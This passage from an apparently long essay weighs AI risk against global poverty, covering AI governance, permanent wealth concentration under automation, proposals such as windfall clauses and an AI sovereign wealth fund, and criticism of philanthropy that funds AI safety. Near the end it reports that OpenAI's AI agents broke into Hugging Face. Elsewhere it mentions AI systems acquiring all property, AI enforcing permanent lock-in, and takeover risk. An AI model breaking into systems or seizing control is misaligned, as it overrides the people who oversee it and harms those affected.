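Poor countries may also suffer more from the same misuse of AI. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks. It leaves open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. The answer probably differs between countries, because defenders need skilled staff and up-to-date software to benefit from AI, while attackers can strike a poor country from anywhere.

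In early 2024, hackers broke into the computers of Malawi's immigration service, and the government stopped issuing passports for weeks, so people who had found work abroad could not travel. Nobody has linked the attack to AI, but it shows how much damage a successful attack can do. The poorest households depend less on computers than most people do, but in much of Africa even people on low incomes now keep savings on their phones, and a fraudster could use a convincing AI-generated voice to steal those savings.

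Disease is the greater danger. The International AI Safety Report says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If someone did release a new pathogen, people in poor countries would probably wait longest for protection, as they did during COVID-19. By the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one vaccine dose, compared with less than a tenth in low-income countries. Poor countries had fewer deaths from COVID-19 than they would have had with older populations, but their youth would not give them the same advantage against a pathogen that also killed young people.

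This gives a donor who cares most about the poor a reason to value one kind of AI safety work. A safeguard that stops a model from helping to design a pathogen protects a child in Chad as much as one in Norway, and Chad doesn't have to pay for it. Stronger hospitals and faster vaccine production would also protect people, but rich countries usually get those first. This argument only supports counting AI safety's benefits to the poor in full. Whether those benefits are large enough depends on the same unknown probabilities as before.

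### Who has a say

Few of the people who face these risks have much influence over them. UNCTAD looked at seven major international initiatives on AI governance outside the United Nations. The G7 countries, all large rich democracies, belonged to all seven, while 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none.

Newer bodies represent more countries. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, at most two from any one country, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to every member state. It scheduled the dialogue's first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

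A seat in these bodies brings information and a chance to object, but little power. The scientific panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do, and the dialogue cannot bind the companies that build the most capable models. Those companies answer mainly to the American and Chinese governments and to their own investors. A relational egalitarian would object to this even if AI made everyone in Chad richer, because a few people in other countries would still decide how much danger Chadians live with.

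## Lasting inequality as a reason to govern how AI's gains are shared

The gaps in AI use between rich and poor countries may close as better models and internet connections spread. Some philosophers and economists worry more about inequality that advanced AI could make permanent. If a small group owned nearly everything and used AI to protect its position, poor people could have no chance of catching up for as long as civilisation lasts. This risk would give egalitarians and prioritarians a strong reason to work on how AI's gains are shared as well as on humanity's survival.

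The argument fails if wealth does not concentrate that far, if the concentration fades with time, or if nobody can do much about it in advance.

### How ownership could concentrate

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describe how AI could make inequality last. Capital, meaning machines, buildings and other productive assets, has always needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when rich people accumulate capital, their returns fall and wages rise. They expect this to stop once AI and robots can do every job. Capital would then stay useful no matter how much of it there was, and nearly all income would go to its owners.

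Ownership is much less equal than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put American income before redistribution at 0.42, wealth at 0.75 and public share ownership at over 0.9. They suggest that after full automation, the income Gini might settle at about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

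Inequality would keep growing if the rich saved more or had access to better investments. Suppose the richest group holds a tenth of all wealth and its wealth grows by 10 percent a year, while everyone else's grows by 8 percent. The group's share would reach 41 percent after a century and 81 percent after two.

Korinek and Stiglitz warned that automation could also take away poor countries' advantage in cheap labour. Trammell and Patel expect that if machines do all the work, incomes per person will stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with. They doubt that natural resources would help much, because resources earn only about 5 percent of world income. To a prioritarian, though, 5 percent would be a lot, since people in extreme poverty now account for only about 0.9 percent of the world's consumption. However, foreigners own many of these resources, including about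 half of South Africa's.

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks the argument relies on an extreme case. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he explains that labour's share of income falls to zero only if machines can replace people perfectly in every task, or if capital can grow forever without its return dropping below what savers demand. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because it quickly makes existing machines obsolete. Capital's share might instead level off at 60 or 70 percent. That would be a big change, but workers could still gain. If labour's share fell from 60 to 30 percent while output quadrupled, total wages would double.

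The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, objects that Trammell and Patel assume people will still own the capital and governments will still enforce their claims to it. He expects AI systems that can own property to end up with all of it. If he is right, inequality among humans is a minor problem, and keeping control of AI has to come first.

### How it could last

Large fortunes have usually shrunk because heirs spent them or because wars and revolutions destroyed them. AI could weaken both checks. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to use more trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital. A robotic army could prevent revolutions, as in Greaves and MacAskill's entrenchment scenario.

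Workers would also lose bargaining power. Trammell and Patel discuss a theory of democracy on which industrial workers won the vote because the economy depended on them and they could organise. Rulers who got their income from machines would have less reason to listen to citizens. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive this, partly because power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, which AI may spread widely. One commenter on their essay objects that biological weapons endanger people more than they endanger a state run by machines. The objection seems right, and a public that kept its influence by threatening to release a pathogen would itself be a catastrophic risk.

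*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI could enforce an arrangement indefinitely. Human officials die, and their successors may have different aims, but an AI system can copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals have not changed. A government could therefore have AI uphold a constitution, including one that reserved power for a few people.

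Settling space could have a similar effect. The distances between stars may make territory much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever claimed a star system first could keep it.

Temporary power matters more if permanent power is about to become possible. In one example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, a dictator who is secure for only ten years uses the time to gain another twenty, and advanced AI arrives within that period. The essay rates lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction, though this is a judgement not derived from data.

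### What would be wrong with it

People may object to such a future for different reasons. Patel thinks it would be unacceptable for a billionaire's heirs to own galaxies even if everyone else had $10 million a year. Zvi would find it acceptable if the political system were stable and people could enjoy their money in peace.

Zvi's answer is close to a sufficiency view, which holds that what matters is that everyone has enough, however much more some people have. The table compares four possible futures.

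| Lasting future | Telic egalitarian | Relational egalitarian | Prioritarian | Sufficiency view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has at least $1,000 a day; a few people own galaxies but cannot rule others | Objects to the gap | Little objection | Little objection | No objection |
| The same incomes, but the owners make the laws and command the army | Objects to the gap | Strong objection | Objects if people's lives go worse as a result | Objects if having enough includes freedom |
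| The owners are rich and everyone else lives on $2 a day | Strong objection | Objects if the poor depend on the owners | Strong objection | Strong objection |
| Everyone lives on $2 a day under an AI ruler | No objection on grounds of equality | Objects to the domination | Strong objection | Strong objection |

Even the telic egalitarian's objection to the first future depends on whether we measure inequality by differences or ratios in well-being. With η = 1 and zero well-being at $1 a day, someone on $1,000 a day has a well-being of 6.9 and someone on $1 billion a day has 20.7. The difference between them is 13.8, up from 3.9 between people on $2 and $100 a day now, but the ratio is 3, down from 6.6.

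A prioritarian could also object to the gap if it made poorer people unhappy. Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that people judge their lives by comparison with others, and that social media has made them feel worse off by widening the group they compare themselves with. Some studies of rich countries find that inequality itself lowers well-being, but Zvi cites a recent review in *Nature* that found no general link between inequality and poor well-being or mental health.

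The sufficiency view gives more reason to worry about the first future once we consider how secure people's incomes are. If people's work has no value and they own little, they depend on charity or on taxes that the owners agree to pay. If the owners had a 1 percent chance each year of cutting off this support, people would have about a 63 percent chance of losing it within a century. Someone who cares only that everyone has enough therefore has a reason to give people votes, legal rights or shares that the owners cannot easily take back.

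### Comparing an unequal future with extinction

Longtermists have often treated preventing existential catastrophe as the only goal that matters for the far future. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against this by splitting the value of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

P₀ is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe without the action, and P₁ is the chance with it. K₀ and K₁ are the corresponding expected values of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe. The first part measures the gain from a better chance of survival, and the second part measures the gain from a better future.

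In the essay's main example, governments consider forming a strong world government to stop terrorists from using biological weapons. The world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and make the future 5 percent less valuable. That loss is larger than the 1 percent of the future's value gained by removing the extinction risk, so the world government does more harm than good.

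The same method can show how bad a lasting inequality would be. Suppose that in a good future everyone lives for 80 years on $1,000 a day. In an unequal future, a tenth of people still do, while the rest get much less. The table gives the share of the good future's value that this inequality would destroy, counting extinction as 100 percent.

| Income of the other nine-tenths | Utilitarian | Sum of square roots | Square roots with a critical level of 100 |
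|---|---|---|---|
| $100 a day | 30% | 17% | 29% |
| $2 a day | 81% | 61% | 107% |

A utilitarian would judge permanent mass poverty to be nearly as bad as extinction, and a prioritarian who uses this critical level would judge it slightly worse. A prioritarian who simply sums the square roots of people's well-being would give inequality less weight relative to extinction than a utilitarian would, because only extinction removes the heavily weighted first units of well-being in each life.

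On the earlier baseline, $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. By the utilitarian figures, the same sum spent on governing how AI's gains are shared would do as much good if it lowered the chance of permanent mass poverty by one in 81,000, or the chance of the milder inequality by one in 30,000. Any estimate of how much this spending would lower either chance is a guess.

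The value of work on distribution also depends on safety. The formula multiplies its second part by P₁ because a better future counts only if humanity survives to reach it. If the chance of surviving advanced AI is one-half, as Irving's estimate implies, improving how AI's gains are shared is worth half as much as it would be if survival were certain.

### Inequality as a cause of catastrophe

Inequality might also make extinction more likely. Schmidt and Juijn (2021), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, argue that reducing income inequality within rich countries would probably lower existential risk. Their argument does not rely on telic egalitarianism, the view that inequality is bad in itself, which Schmidt has criticised for comparing us with past generations.

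Their main argument is that high inequality weakens institutions. It lets rich people and industries bend laws in their favour, and it erodes trust between citizens. Governments then become worse at providing public goods, including protection against dangerous technology. Inequality may also polarise politics, which makes conflict more likely. In an arms race, states are more likely to launch misaligned AI or use weapons by accident.

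Schmidt and Juijn add that inequality seems to raise carbon emissions in rich countries, and that egalitarian societies may encourage the cooperation needed to handle new technology wisely.

Some of the evidence is suggestive. One study found that more equal countries suffered fewer deaths in natural disasters than less equal countries with similar incomes. Another found correlations of up to 0.95 between income inequality and polarisation in the US House of Representatives. Schmidt and Juijn warn that such correlations do not prove causation, and they call the longtermist part of their case somewhat speculative. They also consider that equality could increase risk, because it may speed up economic growth, and faster growth could bring dangerous technology sooner.

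The argument has three steps: that inequality damages institutions, that damaged institutions handle AI worse, and that this makes a catastrophe more likely. Reasonable doubts about each step compound. Someone who treats the steps as independent and gives each even odds should put the probability that all three hold at one in eight.

A $100 billion redistribution programme would have to remove the entire 0.1 percent risk to match the AI safety baseline dollar for dollar. But this comparison overstates the cost of redistribution, because recipients keep the money and the only real costs are administration and any lost output. Cutting inequality may therefore be worthwhile for a government even if it barely affects existential risk. However, Schmidt and Juijn largely set global inequality aside, and their argument gives a donor no reason to help people in Chad before poorer Americans.

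### Proposals for sharing the gains

Trammell and Patel favour a steep tax on capital, with the highest rates for the richest owners, and heavy taxes on large inheritances. Their main worry is that capital can move to avoid the tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, they will have twice as much capital there after about a decade at 5 percent interest, or after a year at 100 percent. A country that refused to join a global tax might attract so much capital that it outgrew all the others and could ignore their sanctions.

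Albrecht has a different worry. As long as firms still need workers, a tax on capital discourages investment and so lowers wages.

A windfall clause relies on companies instead of governments. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed the idea in 2020. An AI company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they reached an extraordinary share of the world economy. For example, if the clause took a fifth of profits above 1 percent of world output, a company with annual profits equal to 5 percent of world output would give away 0.8 percent of world output every year. Making the promise costs little now, because the company will probably never earn that much. But a company that did might also be powerful enough to refuse to pay, and rivals that never signed would owe nothing. By the end of 2025, no leading AI company had publicly adopted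 such a clause.

Shared ownership has drawn the most political attention. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate in June 2026, would require AI and robotics businesses with yearly receipts above $200 million to issue new shares until a public fund held half of each company. A seven-member commission would vote those shares and choose board members. The government could spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year on payments to Americans and on services such as health care and housing.

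The Next Web (2026) reports Sanders's estimate that the fund would hold about $7 trillion. It could then pay out $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 per American. The same money would give each person in extreme poverty about $430 a year, or $1.18 a day, slightly more than their average shortfall of $1.05 a day from the poverty line. At η = 1, giving the money to them would do roughly 44 times as much good as equal payments to Americans who all consumed $40,000 a year. The bill sends no money abroad, although it states that AI's wealth "must benefit humanity".

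According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50 (2026), the bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and the tracker had recorded no further action by August. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Other American proposals are smaller or less definite:

- President Trump has said he wants the public to own part of the leading AI companies, but Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, reports that no legal mechanism exists.
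- OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. At a company value of $850 billion and with the same 5 percent payout, that would give each American about $6 a year.
- Anthropic lists basic income, public wealth funds and shared equity as options if AI causes "unprecedented" unemployment in the United States, Fortune (2026) reports.

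Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) distinguishes the fund's two aims of democratic control of the companies and a public share of the returns. Prioritarians should care mostly about the returns, and relational egalitarians about the control. Public ownership could even make domination worse. 鲍 reports in *美国版“AI全民红利”* that David Sacks, who formerly led AI policy at the White House, warns that it would bring government and AI companies closer together and could lead to mass surveillance. A fund that pays people directly but gives its voting rights to an independent body would reduce this danger.

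Proposals to help poor countries directly are further behind. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body recommended a global fund to give these countries computing power, data and training. The following year, the General Assembly set up its scientific panel and dialogue but did not create the fund. Computing power would help local universities and companies build tools in their own languages, but it would do little for households without electricity.

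Governments could also offer a share of AI's benefits in return for cooperation on safety. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent, since countries that renounced nuclear weapons were promised help with civilian nuclear technology. A similar AI agreement could give poorer countries access to advanced systems if they accepted rules on dangerous ones. It would give rich countries a self-interested reason to share, although countries with little AI of their own would have little to offer in exchange.

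### Whether a rich world would help everyone anyway

Thompson doubts that ownership would matter if robots could meet every material need, and he expects ideas about property to change in such a world. Zvi thinks a very small tax would be enough to keep everyone alive in great comfort, if people stay in control and can enforce it.

Growth would make it cheaper to help the poorest people, but somebody would still have to choose to help them. If the world's consumption grew tenfold while the poorest people's incomes stayed the same, bringing those people up to today's world average of $22 a day would take less than 1 percent of the total. But the world can already afford to raise everyone in extreme poverty to $3 a day, which would take about 0.5 percent of today's consumption if the money reached them without waste, and it has not done so.

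AI could still help the poor without transfers if it made food, medicine and energy cheap enough. That seems more likely for goods that spread easily, such as a new vaccine or a free medical adviser, than for goods that need land or a power grid.

### Against aid and safety work

A donor who counts only people alive now can compare bednets with work on sharing AI's gains. Suppose a world with $1,000 a day for everyone is coming soon, and that people now in extreme poverty would have 40 years to enjoy it. Each of them would lose about 250 units of well-being if left behind on $2 a day, while a child saved by a net gains about 40. Spending $1 billion on distribution would then do as much good as spending it on nets if it added one in 28,000 to the chance that all 811 million people were included.

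Giving priority to the worse-off makes that target harder to reach. If those 811 million people are 30 years old on average, an ex post prioritarian with γ = 1 would need an increase of one in 2,400, because the children saved by nets would otherwise have died very young.

Campaigning could plausibly do that well, because it can redirect other people's money. Suppose the United States creates the $7 trillion fund, and a $1 billion campaign adds one percentage point to the chance that a tenth of its payments go to the world's poorest people for 20 years. The campaign would raise $7 billion in expected aid. If that aid worked as well as nets, the campaign would do seven times as much good as spending the $1 billion on nets. If the campaign added only a tenth of a percentage point, it would do less good than nets. No such fund exists yet, and the campaign would have to persuade American voters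 to give up money already promised to them.

One reason to work on distribution early is that people are more likely to win a share of AI's wealth while companies still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. But if a lasting agreement on sharing that wealth is decades away, money spent now could go towards rules that later governments repeal, and children would die in the meantime who could have been saved with malaria nets.

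Work on distribution can also conflict with work on safety. Putting all advanced AI under one company or government might make it easier to control, but it would give that body the means to rule everyone else. A donor who gives weight to equality should ask who would hold power if a safety proposal succeeded. Some projects avoid the conflict, such as research on preventing developers from secretly building loyalty to themselves into AI systems. This research would lower the risk of a takeover and make it harder for a small group to seize permanent control.

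## Justice-based criticism of philanthropy that funds AI safety

Private donors pay for much of the AI safety work done outside AI companies. Critics complain that this funding diverts money from people who are suffering now, that the rich owe the money to the poor, that a few donors are setting humanity's priorities, and that the donors are funding people in their own circle. Several of these complaints also apply to donations for malaria bednets.

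### Where the money goes

Coefficient Giving gave about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million of that went to long-term and existential risk, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development, according to Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026).

Health funding has since grown quickly. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announces that Coefficient Giving will give $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028, including $2 billion for an expanded malaria programme. That averages $1.5 billion a year, ten times what Coefficient Giving spent on global health in 2025. But Budiman (2026), in *Request for Proposals*, calls the increase in health giving "a temporary surge", partly meant to prepare charities for larger donations from others.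 GiveWell (2026) expects the $427 million it directed in its 2025 financial year to save 86,000 lives, and thinks its grants may exceed $1 billion in 2026.

Wealth from AI companies could far exceed these sums. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and share rights at the end of 2025. It gave away $41 million that year, or 0.02 percent of its holdings. It has approved another $1 billion in the past eight months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

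Anthropic plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a fund for public benefit (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). That stake would be worth $75 billion at the company's $1.5 trillion valuation when it went public in November. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, or $112 billion (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). Many employees also plan to give, but most of their shares are locked up until spring. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies list their shares (Stan, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, 2026). Nobody knows how donors will divide the money between causes.

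Meanwhile, governments are cutting aid. Coefficient Giving (2026) reports that total aid fell by more than 20 percent in 2025, and that health aid is on course to fall over 25 percent from its 2024 level by 2030. Total aid was a little over $200 billion in 2024, so the one-year fall was more than $40 billion, about 80 times Coefficient Giving's grants for long-term risk. The Gates Foundation is spending at least $1 billion over two years on AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers, but its chief executive says the tools cannot make up for the cuts, according to Bishop (2026), in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*.

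### Diversion from present misery

Most of these critics criticize effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where money and work do the most good. It first focused on global poverty and factory farming, and many of its members later turned to AI risk. The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, argues that the longtermist part of the movement "diverts attention from current misery". Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022) argues that money spent preparing for future pandemics cannot also treat today's diseases, so donors give up certain gains for speculative ones.

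That is true of any two uses of money. Whether funding AI safety has meant fewer lives saved depends on what donors would otherwise have done with the money. At $5,500 a life, $490 million spent on nets would have saved about 89,000 people, if the programmes could absorb that much at a constant cost. On the earlier baseline for people now alive, the same sum spent on AI safety would save about 39,000 in expectation.

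People alive now lose when money is diverted to AI safety if all of it would otherwise have bought bed nets. They gain if less than 44 percent of it would have bought nets and the rest would have helped nobody. This break-even share is the cost of saving a life with nets divided by the cost of saving one through AI safety. The table gives the result for different assumptions.

| What $1 billion of AI safety work achieves | Break-even share, counting everyone alive | Break-even share, counting only the extremely poor |
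|---|---|---|
| Cuts extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 (baseline) | 44% | 4.4% |
| Baseline, but with returns 16 times lower | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Cuts the risk by 1 in 10,000 | Any share | 44% |
| Cuts the risk by 1 in 1,000 | Any share | Any share |

The second row adjusts for the growth in funding. Coefficient Giving's grants for long-term risk are more than 16 times what the only major foundation focused on AI risk spent in 2021. If the good done by an extra dollar falls in proportion to total spending, a dollar given to AI safety now does much less good than it did when Greaves and MacAskill wrote.

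Some evidence suggests that the two causes do not compete for every dollar. Abi Olvera writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that AI safety is becoming a separate movement, and that many people join it because they care about AI, not because of effective altruism. Those people might never have donated to buy malaria nets. AI wealth is also starting to fund nets. The Against Malaria Foundation announces in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that it will receive part of the proceeds if those investments do well.

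But Coefficient Giving's main donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, fund both AI safety and global health, and they could have given GiveWell every dollar they put into AI safety. The growth in their health giving doesn't change this, because it shows only that they have more to spend or want to spend it sooner.

The claim about attention is harder to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk did not make participants less worried about AI's present harms, such as bias and misinformation. But the experiments measured opinions only over a few minutes, and they did not cover poverty or how foundations and journalists set their agendas over years.

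The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped inspire effective altruism, defends the movement's record in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). He cites the $1.4 billion that GiveWell has directed to charities, enough to save an expected 340,000 lives, and contrasts it with the Trump administration's cuts to foreign aid. He also thinks AI safety is a reasonable concern, since the people building AI warn that it might wipe out humanity. But he was answering attacks from the administration, and his comparison is a weaker reply to Crary, who would also oppose the aid cuts.

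Crary's criticism applies to effective altruism as a whole, including bednets as much as AI safety. She thinks it draws money away from movements for social change because it measures the effects of single programmes and overlooks the injustices that keep people poor. Olvera gives examples that partly answer this criticism, such as support for banning the pesticides people most often use in suicides and for removing lead from paint. Both changed what companies may sell, so effective altruists sometimes work on laws as well as on distributing goods. But neither did much to change who holds power, which is what Crary cares about.

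### Valuing lives by their effect on the future

Critics often cite a passage on the long-run effects of saving a life from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Because rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers, Beckstead found it plausible that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal". He later ran the FTX Future Fund, a large longtermist grantmaker. Crary paraphrases the passage and presents it as evidence of a racist strain in longtermist thinking.

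Beckstead's defenders say that he was comparing the effects of saving people, not their worth, and that other things are far from equal because saving a life costs so much less in a poor country. The second point is strong. American transport officials value a life at $7 million or more, about 1,300 times what it costs to save one with bed nets. Even if ripple effects were proportional to income, saving someone who lives on $100 a day would have only 50 times the ripple effects of saving someone who lives on $2, so bed nets would still do more good per dollar.

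The first point doesn't remove the moral problem. Suppose a hospital had one dose of a drug and two patients, one from Norway and one from Chad. Other things would then be equal, and Beckstead's reasoning would favour the Norwegian. A prioritarian would normally favour the patient whose life had gone worse, but ripple effects that reached enough people could outweigh any finite priority given to that patient.

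In *Moral demands and the far future* (2021), Andreas Mogensen argues that utilitarianism seems to imply that any duty to people who are badly off now gives way to the duty to improve the far future. Philosophers have usually assumed instead that utilitarianism requires rich people to give most of their money to people in extreme poverty.

In 1972 Singer argued that if you pass a child drowning in a shallow pond, you must save the child even if it ruins your clothes, and that people in rich countries must give to aid for the same reason. If the clothes were a suit you were about to sell for $4,000 to fund AI safety, then on Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, donating that money would do as much good as saving 4,000 lives. A utilitarian who accepted the estimate should therefore let the child drown.

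Greaves and MacAskill argue that we ought to act on the larger stakes when doing so breaks no serious moral constraint. They don't say that we ought always to choose the larger total, and hardly anyone would accept that. If rich donors owe their money to the poor, spending it on something else might break a serious constraint.

### What the rich owe

In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries harm the poor, rather than merely failing to help them, by upholding international rules that foreseeably keep people poor when fairer rules are possible. For example, these rules let whoever seizes power in a country sell its oil and borrow in its name, which rewards coups and leaves the citizens with the debt. Pogge therefore regards money for the global poor as compensation for harm rather than charity.

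If that is right, a donor's calculations about where money does the most good are partly irrelevant. Someone who owes a farmer $100 can't spend it on AI safety instead, even if that would reduce the farmer's own risk of death by more than the $100 could, because the farmer gets to decide how to use the money. This differs from giving priority to the worst-off. A prioritarian would help the worst-off person regardless of who caused the poverty, while a debtor has to pay the creditor even if someone else is poorer.

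Whether the debt exists depends on what we compare the present rules with. Mathias Risse, in *How Does the Global Order Harm the Poor?* (2005), objects that living standards have improved enormously under these rules. The large fall in extreme poverty since 1990 supports him. Pogge can reply that a harm that shrinks each year is still a harm, and that we should compare the present rules with the fairer ones governments could have adopted. That seems correct, but nobody can say with much confidence how poor people would have fared under those fairer rules, so the size of any debt is very uncertain.

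The debt to the global poor would also have a limit. Pogge proposed a levy on natural resources that would raise about 1 percent of world output for them. If a donor's share were 1 percent of their income and they gave away 10 percent, they could meet the debt and still spend nine-tenths of their giving on AI safety. The complaint is strongest against rich people who fund AI safety and give nothing to the poor.

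Pogge's principle also strengthens poor people's complaint that AI companies expose them to a risk of extinction. Funding safety research would help to answer that complaint, but it would not settle any older debt. The public-benefit fund might eventually help to settle such a debt, since Anthropic says it could pay particular groups directly. But the company's example is workers whose jobs AI disrupts, few of whom are likely to be among the world's poorest people.

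### Who sets the priorities

Some critics object to large philanthropy even when the money does good. Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that a big donation is an exercise of power, because it directs resources to public ends without giving the public a say. The public also pays for part of the donation through tax relief, which *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) puts at up to 73 cents of every dollar that an ultra-wealthy American gives.

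Emma Saunders-Hastings's *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) argues on relational egalitarian grounds that even generous and effective gifts can put donors above the people they help, who have to accept the donors' judgment of what is good for them. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, claims that the technology elite took up the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. That may be true of some donors, but a bad motive for giving does not show that the cause is bad.

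Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp apply the complaint to existential risk in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argue that the field relies on beliefs few people share, including that humanity should develop technology as far as it can and spread into space. Researchers who hold those beliefs then decide which dangers count and which remedies are acceptable, although everyone would have to live with the results. Cremer and Kemp want a wider range of people and moral views involved.

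One donor's opinions could matter a great deal. For example, Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a 2010 blog post that an adult's death was "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". The poor people whom IDinsight surveyed in Ghana and Kenya took the opposite view. There is no sign that the post guides anybody's giving now, but if it did, Amodei's weights would make bed nets look much less valuable, and nobody in Ghana could overrule them.

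Reich also defends foundations, arguing that because they do not have to please voters or customers, they can fund slow, risky experiments that governments and companies avoid, and democratic governments can later adopt what works. This fits AI safety rather well, since donors paid for AI safety research years before most politicians had heard of it. The argument applies less to bed nets, which governments already know work. It is also weaker when donors try to influence the public decision. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is paying for news coverage of AI, which could affect what voters think about the risk.

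Democratic control of the money would not necessarily help the poor either. Elected governments made the aid cuts of 2025, and people in Chad cannot vote in American elections. A relational egalitarian should therefore want more than to move the money from donors to rich countries' governments. Poor people would need a real say over spending on both bed nets and AI, and especially over AI systems that could give a few people lasting control.

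### Funding insiders

Jacob Davis argues in the Jacobin article that effective altruism's founding principles now matter less than supporting a small community around the technology industry. He points to the many conferences, think tanks and fellowships that Coefficient Giving and other funders pay for. Émile Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, cites the $18.5 million that the charity Effective Ventures spent on a historic house in Oxfordshire for the movement's events. At $5,500 a life, that money would have saved about 3,400 people if spent on bed nets. Effective Ventures later put the house up for sale, so the final cost is the upkeep and any loss on the resale.

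Crary describes a clearer conflict of interest. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote "The Case for Strong Longtermism", advised the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX financed. The fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, his main organisation, and $15 million to another group he advised. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud.

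Funding people who share your concerns is not always self-dealing. Cancer charities mostly fund cancer researchers, and the funders and researchers often know each other. But a new drug has to pass a trial in which outsiders can see whether patients live longer. No trial can show whether a fellowship has lowered the risk of extinction, so the funders and recipients largely have to judge the work themselves. Close ties between them are therefore more worrying in AI safety than equally close ties in malaria control, where deaths can be counted.

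The funders also have a financial interest in Anthropic, in which Moskovitz was an early investor. Pollard reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. This removes the most obvious motive for treating the company leniently, but the value of the stake still affects how much they can give away. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen to AI safety funding if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value, since so many AI safety donors depend on those companies.

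In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit, to help investigate. Stan points out that Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which expects much of its future funding growth to come from AI wealth. Nobody has shown that this affected the investigation. But an investigator whose funding depends on the industry's success has a reason to be lenient, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was lenient.

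The Carnegie Council essay suggests that a billionaire who has invested in AI might fund longtermism to promote worries about extinction, distracting the public from present harms and delaying regulation. Some of the work Olvera describes does not fit this theory. She knows AI safety researchers who try to stop companies from evading export controls on chips, and those controls reduce chip makers' sales. But the controls may also protect American AI companies from Chinese rivals, so this work is not clear evidence against the theory.

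Davis also argues that the money is misspent because AI safety is no longer neglected. He says that Anthropic, which he calls a leading safety organisation, is worth $1.5 trillion. But that figure reflects investors' guesses about future profits rather than spending on safety, and a larger AI industry could just as well be more dangerous. His stronger argument is that much safety research also makes AI more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, made chatbots more useful as well as better behaved. Charitable money for this kind of work partly subsidises the companies' products and could even increase the risk. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, concludes that other people should take the lead.

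### If the risk were known to be high

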